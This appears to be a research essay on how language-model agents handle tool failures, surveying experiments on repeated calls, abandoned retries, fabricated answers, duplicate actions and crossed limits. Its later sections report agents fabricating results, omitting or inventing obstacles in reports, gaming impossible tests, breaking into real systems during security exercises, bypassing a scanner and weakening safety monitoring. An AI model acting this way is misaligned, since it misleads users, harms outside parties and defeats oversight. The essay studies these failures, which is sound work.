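As before, C is the transcript, a is the call and o is its output, here an error message. π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes a after reading C. G is about +2.3 if recording the failure lowers the probability of the call from 0.10 to 0.01, and about −2.3 if it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.10.

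The average gain was negative in all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Across the models it was −17.38, or about −1.03 per token (a word fragment). The record of the failure therefore multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8 on average.

To make the result easier to interpret, Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total probability that the models gave these four calls rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. The share rose from 0.14 to 0.88 in the smallest model and from 0.01 to 0.25 in Llama-3.2-1B.

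These models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might simply have copied a call that was now in front of them. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. This splits the change into two parts:

effect of the call's text = log π(a | C + (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

effect of marking it as failed = log π(a | C + (a, o)) − log π(a | C + (a, n))

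The contributions from the call's text and from marking it as failed add up to −G. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the text contributed 11.67 and the failure marking 2.24, for a total of 13.91. Overall, the text accounted for 83 percent of the effect.

The second number was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message named the tool and the faulty argument again. It would have been large and negative if the models had used the message well. In a second test, where the models repaired short Python programs, real error messages pushed them slightly away from the faulty program, but having the program's text in the transcript typically had an effect about 61 times as strong.

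Copying also makes the correct call more likely, because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.30 on average, compared with 17.38 for the failed call, so the failed call became more likely relative to the correct one.

Wording the error as a bare category name or as a detailed message with a hint about the correct argument made no measurable difference to the chance that the model repeated the call. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect either. When the transcript showed the same call failing twice, the call's log-probability was 3.33 higher than after one failure, so a small model that starts to loop becomes less likely to stop.

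### Why deleting the failed call made things worse

If the text of the failed call causes the repetition, deleting that text might prevent it. Gumaan tested this by running Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 short tasks with different harnesses. The model always chose the most probable next token.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks completed |
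|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Keeps both, with a standing instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Deletes both | 80% | 33% |
| Replaces them with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps both, but prevents the model from writing the same call again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the call and the error restores the transcript that led to the mistake. A model run without randomness then receives the same input and makes the same call. With some randomness, it would occasionally make a different one, so the 80 percent figure applies only to models run without randomness.

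Replacing a failed call with a description of the failure leaves the model no call to copy. For example, the transcript could record that a first attempt to find a contact failed because the tool didn't recognise an argument's name. In the probability tests, a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well as a full description, which suggests that removing the call matters more than explaining the error.

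With only 24 tasks, the fall from 31 to 16 percent is within the margin of error, but the rise to 80 percent is well outside it. The harnesses that clearly reduced repetition didn't help the model complete more tasks. The instruction seemed to help it complete more tasks without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan leaves the reason open.

An agent can stop repeating a failed call without fixing the error in it. In one task, the model had converted 88 kilometres to miles and had to save the answer in a file, but it wrote the number in a form the tool couldn't parse. With the ordinary harness, it made the same call five times. When the harness blocked exact repeats, the model kept the faulty number and added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. This run had a perfect score for avoiding exact repeats, but the model never wrote the file.

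### Do larger models have the same problem?

Larger models copied less than smaller ones from the same family. In a straight-line fit to Gumaan's six models, the gain reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan therefore argued against relying on the 38 billion figure.

Woo and colleagues have since calculated the same gain for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using their own scenarios. The gain was +0.45 per token for the smaller group of models and +0.52 for the larger, but in about 12 percent of cases, recording the failure made the call more likely.

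For most models above a few billion parameters, a recorded failure seems to discourage repetition. The two studies used different tools and errors, so they don't show at what size the effect reverses, and neither included the largest commercial models. Gemini-3-Flash's loops show that a capable model can still repeat itself, perhaps for a different reason, such as arriving at the same search again from the same question.

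A positive gain can be harmful after a transient error, when repeating the failed call is usually the right next step. If the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, the agent is less likely to reach its goal.

### Giving up after a temporary error

Woo and colleagues found this opposite mistake in most of the models they tested. They wrote 60 scenarios in which an agent looks something up, such as a flight's status or a parcel's location, and the lookup fails. In one version the error is transient, in another it is permanent, and in a third there is a mistake the agent can repair. The tools only read information, so a retry could do no harm.

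When the error appeared in the tool's result, as it usually does, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call after at most 37 percent of transient errors. One of the five, Qwen3-8B, never repeated the call and completed none of these tasks, even when the conversation continued for up to five turns. The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call after 98 percent of transient errors, but it also kept calling tools after 98 percent of permanent errors.

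Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B therefore made opposite mistakes, but neither distinguished transient errors from permanent ones. Qwen3-8B would look sensible in a test with only permanent failures, and Llama-3.1-8B would look persistent in one with only transient failures. A simple measure of this ability is the share of transient errors after which a model repeats the call, minus the share of permanent errors after which it fails to stop. A perfect agent scores 100 points, and one that ignores the kind of error scores 0.

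Woo and colleagues also tried moving the error into the user's earlier message. They removed the failed call and its result from the conversation and added a note to that message listing the failed call, its arguments and the error, but no advice. The table shows how this changed each model's behaviour.

| Model | Error in the tool's result: repeats after transient / fails to stop after permanent | Difference | Error in a note: repeats after transient / fails to stop after permanent | Difference |
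|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% / 0% | 37 | 100% / 70% | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% / 0% | 0 | 100% / 40% | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% / 98% | 0 | 100% / 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% / 0% | 12 | 95% / 0% | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% / 0% | 30 | 100% / 7% | 93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% / 0% | 33 | 100% / 0% | 100 |

Three of the models improved greatly. Gemma 4 12B, for example, almost always retried after a transient error and always stopped after a permanent one. It could evidently distinguish the two by the error text, although it hadn't acted on the difference when the same text came in a tool's result. Qwen2.5-7B only became more likely to call tools, whether or not a retry could help.

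### Advice, and what the model can still see

In other versions, Woo and colleagues added a sentence of advice for each kind of error. For a transient error, the advice was that the failure was temporary and a retry should succeed. These results measure how well a model follows advice, so they don't show whether it can diagnose an error alone. But they are useful for comparing positions, because the advice was the same in each one.

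Putting the advice in the tool's result raised Qwen3-8B's retry rate after transient errors only from 0 to 8 percent. With the same sentence in the note instead, the model retried after every transient error and stopped after every permanent one.

Llama-3.1-8B never stopped after a permanent error when the failed call was missing from the conversation. Even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", it did not stop in any of 60 attempts. When the researchers kept the failed call and added a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts. It also stopped in 58 of 60 when the transcript contained three failed calls. In Gumaan's much smaller models, by contrast, each further failure made another repeat more likely.

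The researchers therefore tested a second arrangement, which keeps the failed call and puts the note and advice in a new user message after it. The change mattered even for a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped after 95 percent of permanent errors in the ordinary arrangement, 2 percent when the note replaced the failed call, and 100 percent when the call stayed and the note followed it. For most other models, the two arrangements with a note worked about equally well.

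They also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. The models took the correct next action after 21 to 23 percent of errors in the ordinary arrangement, and after 56 to 58 percent when the note and advice followed the failed call. The 30 points came from only six sessions, and a response counted as correct if any one of its calls was right.

### Does better delivery help agents finish tasks?

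To find out whether a correct next step helps the agent complete its task, Woo and colleagues built the second arrangement into the program that runs the model, with fixed rules for recognising each kind of error. They tested it on the simplest level of ToolMaze, where no alternative route exists.

| Share of ToolMaze runs passed | 7–8B models, ordinary | 7–8B models, with note | 32–70B models, ordinary | 32–70B models, with note |
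|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61% | 60% | 83% | 86% |
| Transient explicit error | 3% | 28% | 45% | 55% |
| Permanent explicit error | 48% | 51% | 51% | 62% |

The gain, averaged over transient and permanent errors, was 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. Most of the smaller models' gain came from retrying after transient errors. An agent only had to stop to pass after a permanent error, so the results don't show whether better delivery helps an agent find another route.

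The gains might have been larger if the program had recognised more errors. Its rules gave the right advice for 30 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 4 percent and none for the rest. A comparison version, given the exact fault the researchers had injected, did 17 to 19 points better, even though it placed its advice in the tool's result, where advice had usually worked less well. Identifying the kind of error can therefore matter more than where the advice appears.

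The note made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet. The score changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Exact knowledge of the fault didn't help either.

Kraishan's results suggest a reason for Woo and colleagues' null result. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Runs with a timeout or a renamed parameter matched a fault-free run about 59 percent of the time, so these faults did little lasting damage that better advice could prevent. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9 percent, and Woo and colleagues' program gives no advice about missing tools because it classes them as ambiguous. The null result is therefore weak evidence that delivery doesn't matter.

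### An error signal without a fixed direction

An agent meets the correction criterion only if it changes its behaviour in the right direction after an error. A thermostat's wiring fixes that direction, but the same error text in a transcript can push an agent either way. Gemma 4 12B usually failed to retry when the text was in the tool's result, but almost always retried when it was moved to a note. In Gumaan's small models, the record of a failed call had the opposite of its intended effect, much like Ashby's autopilot with its ailerons connected the wrong way round.

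The same model can also give up too early in one task and harness and retry too often in another. Qwen3-8B never retried after a transient error in the short lookup scenarios. But when Woo and colleagues ran it in a coding agent, Qwen Code, it made an average of 7.7 requests to a data service that always refused access. With the note and advice, it made one request and reported the problem. There were only six such tasks, but the contrast with the lookup scenarios is large enough to make "gives up easily" a doubtful description of the model itself.

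Repeating or changing an action is therefore evidence of correction only if the experimenter knows which would help. A fair test has to include cases where repeating the action helps and cases where changing it does, and it should keep the error messages in the same place in the transcript in both.

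## What do agents do when the feedback is missing or misleading?

An error message can mislead an agent, but it at least shows that something has gone wrong. Many failures produce no error message, and a feedback system can't correct an error it doesn't detect. For example, a thermostat with a faulty thermometer can't detect the fault because it has no second reading to compare with the first.

When a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, nothing prompts a language-model agent to check it, so the agent has to check unprompted to detect the error. Other evidence is usually available. The agent can count the rows in a table, read a file with a different tool, or look up a booking it has just changed. In ToolMaze, agents recovered much less often from silent failures than from explicit ones, though the recovery rate doesn't show what agents told their users when they didn't recover.

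### Real files and false totals

Kaynar and colleagues built a testbed, RetryRealistic, that records what agents report. Its agents work with real files and databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a "permission denied" message comes from the operating system, not a script. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it. The testbed causes one of nine faults at a chosen call. Four agents attempted every task three times under each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Another language model compared the agents' final answers with the true ones.

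| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek recovered about equally often, but Claude Haiku was more likely to assert a false answer when it didn't reach the right one (about half the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for DeepSeek).

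The kind of fault also mattered. These are the results for six of the nine faults, averaged over the four agents:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Some of the data, marked as a success | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed output | Garbled data, marked as a success | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | An error that may clear on a retry | 60% | 15% | 25% |
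| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Login required | A refusal from the server or tool | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Database locked | An error that may clear on a retry | 55% | 6% | 39% |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. But the type of fault explains only about 6 percent of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4 percent, so most of the variance is unexplained.

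The agent that read half of a sales table and reported $32,000 in revenue instead of $48,750 shows why partial data are hazardous. Even if it had known that half the rows were missing, it couldn't have worked out the total from the rows it had. Doubling its sum would have overshot by $15,250, almost as large an error as the one it made, because the missing rows came to only $16,750. It needed another source of evidence. The fault affects calls to one tool, so counting the rows another way, such as with a command that counts the lines in a file, could have exposed the gap.

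An agent that is refused access has no figure to report unless it invents one, with the refusal still in its transcript. Most agents reported the problem instead, but the 78 percent depends partly on a testbed rule that stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that rule, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 10 to 82 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4 percent.

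Different kinds of faults tend to affect different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also varied the response to the same call in the same 27 tasks. Agents fabricated in 35 percent of runs when the call returned partial data, 20 percent when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16 percent when it returned a refusal. This is much better evidence that plausible fragments cause false answers than a comparison across different tasks. The effect was large for DeepSeek, which fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, but small for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37 percent with partial data and 33 percent with a refusal.

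The 38 percent in the table is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-result fault was applied, it changed nothing, for instance when the call returned only one row.

### Does retrying make agents more honest?

Agents that kept retrying a failed call fabricated less. For faults that never clear, the results were:

| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
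|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| 2 | 84 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 11% | 7% | 82% |

The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated read comes back as a success. Runs with truncated data therefore fall mostly into the first row, however the agent behaves, and raise that row's fabrication rate. Among runs where the fault was a refusal, the agents fabricated 11 to 15 percent of the time, whatever the number of retries, so these results don't show that repeated failure teaches an agent to be honest.

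The scoring also contributes, because it counts a run with no answer as an honest failure. An agent that repeats a failing call until its 20 steps run out therefore gets the same grade as one that explains the problem.

We can't tell from Kaynar and colleagues' runs whether retrying helps with silent faults, because the agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. An experimenter would have to make some agents retry and compare them with others facing the same fault. A retry wouldn't have exposed the gap in the sales table anyway, because that fault persists and the same call would have returned partial data again. To detect a persistent silent fault, an agent needs a check that differs from the call that failed.

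### Reasoning, instructions and a checker

Kaynar and colleagues call the agents' main mistake "silent ingestion," meaning that the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on them. Writing out its reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice the fault. When agents had to choose actions without writing any reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17 to 26 percent of all faulted runs, and from 38 to 52 percent of those with partial results. The share of correct answers stayed at about 46 percent, so reasoning led the agents to admit failure more often but didn't help them find more right answers.

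Telling agents never to state a value that no tool had supplied helped mainly when they already knew there was a problem. The instruction cut fabrication after a "permission denied" error from 15 to 6 percent, but it made no useful difference when results were partial, where the rate went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that mistakes a partial table for a complete one has no reason to think the instruction applies.

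The researchers then added a checker. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the transcript after an error has appeared and can advise the agent at each step. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code tests whether its main figures appear in any tool result, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the tools returned. Finally, the stronger model checks whether the answer addresses the question that was asked. If the answer fails, the agent may revise it once.

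The checker raised the share of correct answers from 46 to 56 percent and reduced fabrication from 17 to 11 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from a stronger model's advice rather than the checks. Checking with code still worked better than asking a model whether an answer looked fabricated, which had led an early version to reject 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

Partial data remained the weak point, with fabrication falling only from 38 to 32 percent. The supervising model acts only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The code can't catch a total like the $32,000 either, because that total matches the rows received.

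### Failures that a tool marks as successes

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 2026) tested more directly whether it matters that a tool reports its own failure. They asked agents for exact values, such as a bank balance or the stock of a product. Only one tool could supply these values, and it never did. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as claiming to have no access to account balances.

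Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model tested, gave no dishonest answers in 172 cases where the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45 percent of answers were dishonest, compared with 23 percent when it returned corrupted text. These counts include answers that repeat the unusable text, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which most users would recognise as a fault, so the percentages don't measure how often the model gave convincing falsehoods.

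Missing data are dangerous mainly when the remaining data are enough to produce an answer. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was missing, and truncation caused dishonest answers in only 3.5 percent of cases. This low rate seems to contradict Kaynar and colleagues, but every row in their sales table looked complete, and the agent could still calculate a total.

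Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 percent by requiring the model to state on a line before its answer whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Telling the model to check the data, without requiring this line, reduced them only to 6.5 percent. The line works like an error signal that the model writes for itself. But every case in the benchmark was a failure, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't show how often the line would make an agent reject good data.

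### Results from tools that never ran

Some agents report a tool's result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models for this, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5 percent for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum estimates because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

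The harness was largely responsible for the runs in which the agent executed no tool. A model is supposed to write a tool call and wait for the result, but some models went on to write the answer they expected. The harness accepted that answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the agent had no result to correct its guess against. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61 percent of runs with this harness but in 93.5 percent with its built-in call format, so the rates depend on both the model and the harness.

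Gurram also tested misleading feedback. After a model wrote its first call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, changing London to Manchester, for example, and returned the result of the altered call. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers was 52 percent without the change and 75 percent with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the right argument. Gemini 2.0 Flash was almost unaffected, but only because it rarely ran a tool and was wrong about 95 percent of the time in both conditions.

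Evaluators can also lack feedback. A panel of three language models, given a description of each task but not the correct tool results, found only a 2.5-percentage-point increase in errors on the same pairs.

### Did the action go through?

A timeout doesn't show whether an email or payment went through. Li measured how often agents then perform an action twice, using six simulated services. The services log every effect, so a duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it. The table gives the rates for the six strongest of nine models.

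| What happened | What an immediate check shows | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action went through, but the confirmation got lost | Usually, that the action is done | 0.5% |
| The request is still on its way and arrives after 90 seconds | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice and reported success | A duplicate, but no error prompts a check | 74% |

These models nearly always checked before retrying, which protected them in the first case but misled them in the second. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after it was sent, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault, asked a human operator, and published only once.

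All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending the request again still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose records lag behind events, and they waited for the length of the documented lag, counting from the error. But the lag only starts when the request arrives, which they had no way of knowing.

A check that can miss the action may be worse than no check. Agents duplicated about 30 percent of the unprotected actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13 percent of those they couldn't. When they couldn't look up an action, the strongest models usually asked the operator, who always knew the truth in this simulation but might not in practice.

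Checking whether an action took effect still works better than retrying blindly. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) put a wrapper around the tools of a small Gemini model. After an unclear result, the wrapper checks whether the intended change has taken place, and retries at most once if it hasn't. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They ran each task 25 times per method at three levels of simulated faults.

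At the highest level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent in the customer task and from 76 to 20 percent in the invoice task. Success rose from 64 to 100 percent in the customer task, where a second welcome message counts as a failure, but only from 96 to 100 percent in the invoice task. The comparison favors the wrapper because the researchers had instructed the ordinary agent to retry without checking. It therefore measures the harm done by blind retries but not how often agents choose to make them. In a separate run of the customer task, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, with 80 percent success against 72.

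*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) says a tool can help with such uncertainty in two ways: by providing evidence of what happened, or by making the same next step safe whatever happened. An idempotency key, a label that stops a service from executing the same request twice, does the second, so an agent can act correctly without an error signal. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28 to 4 percent. Many real tools give agents little help of either kind, however. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) surveyed 98,291 tools and found that the four standard labels describing a tool's behaviour include neither a key nor a way to ask whether a request went through.

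A key makes a retry safe only if the agent reuses the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timeout, an inconclusive "not found" and a valid key, and it retried with that key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed a useless key as a "Candidate recovery key", the model used the valid key in only 10 trials and the useless one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in the rest. When the prompt instead called the useless key an "Alternative key string", the model used the valid one in 39 trials. Two larger models from the same series were right every time.

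Liu and colleagues count a retry with the wrong key as unjustified even if the original request had failed and the retry creates no duplicate. If only the outcome were scored, the agent would get credit for being lucky.

Users can't rely on the agent's report to find these errors. In Li's main experiment, agents declared the task complete in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate. The reporting form had a field for actions whose outcome was uncertain, but in 80 percent of those runs the agent declared success and left the field empty.

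## When does a workaround go beyond what the task allowed?

An agent can finish its task, report it truthfully and still have done something its user would not have allowed. Suppose the price provider in the share example has shut down. The agent could take the price from a second free provider, or it could log in to a paid one with a password it found in a colleague's email. Either way, the message contains the correct €180. Both routes count as correction by an alternative route, and a persistence score based on steps toward the goal would count them the same way.

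### Limits besides the goal

A task usually has limits as well as a goal, and a good regulator stays within all the limits even when that means missing the goal. Suppose the wiring in the house that loses 100 watts per degree can safely carry only 2 kilowatts. When it is −5°C outside, keeping the house at 20°C takes 2.5 kilowatts. A controller that senses only temperature will draw that much, hold the room at 20°C and overheat the wires. A better controller also senses the current and lets the room settle at 15°C.

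An agent's job is harder because users state the goal but leave out most of the limits, such as not using a colleague's password. A limit can also look like a fault. "Permission denied" may mean that someone set the file's permissions incorrectly, or that its owner wants to keep the agent out. In Kaynar and colleagues' testbed, DeepSeek usually got past this error once the researchers allowed agents to change a file's permissions. This was successful recovery because they had lifted the rule against such changes, and the same commands would have been a breach if the rule had still applied.

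### Tasks with no honest solution

Researchers can test whether an agent respects a limit by giving it a goal it can reach only by breaking that limit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with programming tasks, in which tests check the code an agent writes. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to reject 7. Some altered tests contained a single wrong value, and others required two different outputs for the same input.

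Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks whose tests had been altered so that correct code would fail them. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that passes must therefore have violated the specification or changed the tests. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate, which should ideally be zero.

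On realistic tasks involving many files, GPT-5 passed 76 percent when one value was wrong and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that gave a wrong answer only for the input in the test.

The wording of the instructions mattered a lot on the short problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under looser instructions and 1 percent under the strict ones, while o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33 percent of the time under the strict ones. The loosest instructions were to write code that met the specification and passed every test, which was impossible, so some of that 92 percent may reflect a reasonable guess about whether the user cared more about the specification or the tests. This explanation is weaker for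 the realistic tasks, where strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

Feedback also increased cheating. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average cheating rate rose from 33 to 38 percent, while the average share of ordinary tasks they solved rose from 80 to 83 percent. Each failed test gave an agent a chance to correct a real mistake, but also another reason to look for a way around the test.

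Although the strict instructions told agents to stop, the harness made them use a fixed number of turns and kept returning failures. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a phrase that an agent could submit to flag the task for a human and end the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have depended on their having no way to end the run.

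Newer tests use security exercises, in which an agent exceeds the limits by attacking a system it was not authorised to touch. Their results conflict. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that when tasks were hard or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on third-party software in 29.2 percent of the institute's runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra often recognised the scope of the task in its written reasoning and exceeded it anyway. It exceeded the scope much less often once the researchers specified that anything not listed was out of scope. A model's score on one such test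 is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat limits elsewhere.

### Attacks on real systems

Agents have also crossed limits outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

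| Model | Obstacle | Limit it crossed | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required an account on a public software repository | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | A simulation |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
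| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the secret on the intended target | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted a user's account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut itself off from its target | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal data | Part of the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but another configuration error kept the abandon command from working. Someone who saw only its actions would have called it extremely persistent.

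Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models risked harm to finish a task and explained away signs that the harm was real. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the original run one at a time, the copies classified 79 percent as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three results that way and had mostly interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

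OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less harmful case. An internal model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. But the public benchmark's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models gave up on posting there when they met restrictions on outside access. The new model kept trying for an hour, got past the restrictions and posted its results publicly.

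In another task, the same model tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Telling the user gave them a chance to object, but didn't make the workaround acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it after training it further and adding a monitor that reviews whole runs as well as single actions.

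### Obstacles missing from the report

The user is part of a slower feedback loop around the agent. The user can supply a missing file or change the task only if the agent reports that the file is missing.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes this finding from the models' system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. Suppose an agent has to summarise five contracts but can't find one of the files. It could deliver an accurate summary of the other four without mentioning the fifth. Unlike a fabricated result, such a report need not contain a false statement, so checking each sentence against the tool results would find nothing wrong.

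Agents can also report obstacles that aren't there. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra reporting blockers that didn't exist or that it had caused itself during safety research work, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. ToolMaze can safely give credit for stopping because the experimenters caused the fault and know it is real. In ordinary use, someone has to check whether the reported obstacle is real.

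### Misreading, excess or avoidance?

An agent may cross a limit because it misread an instruction, pursued the task too hard, or tends to get around limits in general. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* says this might be benign over-persistence, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged having no "satisfying explanation".

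The three explanations predict different responses when an experimenter changes the task.

| Explanation | The limit becomes clearer | The agent gets a permitted way to finish or stop | The limit isn't in the way of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | It respects the limit | It may still cross the limit | It crosses the limit only by accident |
| Excessive pursuit of the task | It may still cross the limit | It takes the permitted way | It respects the limit |
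| Tendency to avoid limits | It may still cross the limit | It may still cross the limit | It crosses the limit anyway |

Anthropic edited the transcripts of its incidents and reran the models from chosen points. Claude Opus 4.7's attack looks mostly like a misreading. Adding a record that showed the company was a real, long-established business barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's site, from 69 percent of replays to about 67 percent. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read the site. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

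But Opus 4.7 had made little effort to read its instructions correctly. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always admitted that it had no permission. It could work out what it was allowed to do but rarely did so unprompted, much as the models in Everitt and colleagues' experiments could measure blocks carefully but didn't.

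Misreading explains less of what Mythos 5 did. Just before it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11 percent of replays, and in 88 percent when given stronger evidence of a real system. It went ahead about 45 percent of the time regardless of the strength of the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

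A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it ended the transcript, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The model could evidently apply the limit, but often failed to after a few turns of its own activity. This fits excessive pursuit better than misreading, since the reminder's wording was the same in both cases.

The internal research model provides the best evidence for excessive pursuit. Anthropic added an instruction that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, the model could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. GPT-5's fall from 54 to 9 percent in ImpossibleBench fits this pattern. However, Anthropic's instruction also hinted that the environment might be faulty and removed the threat of a bad score,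 so permission to stop may not explain the whole change.

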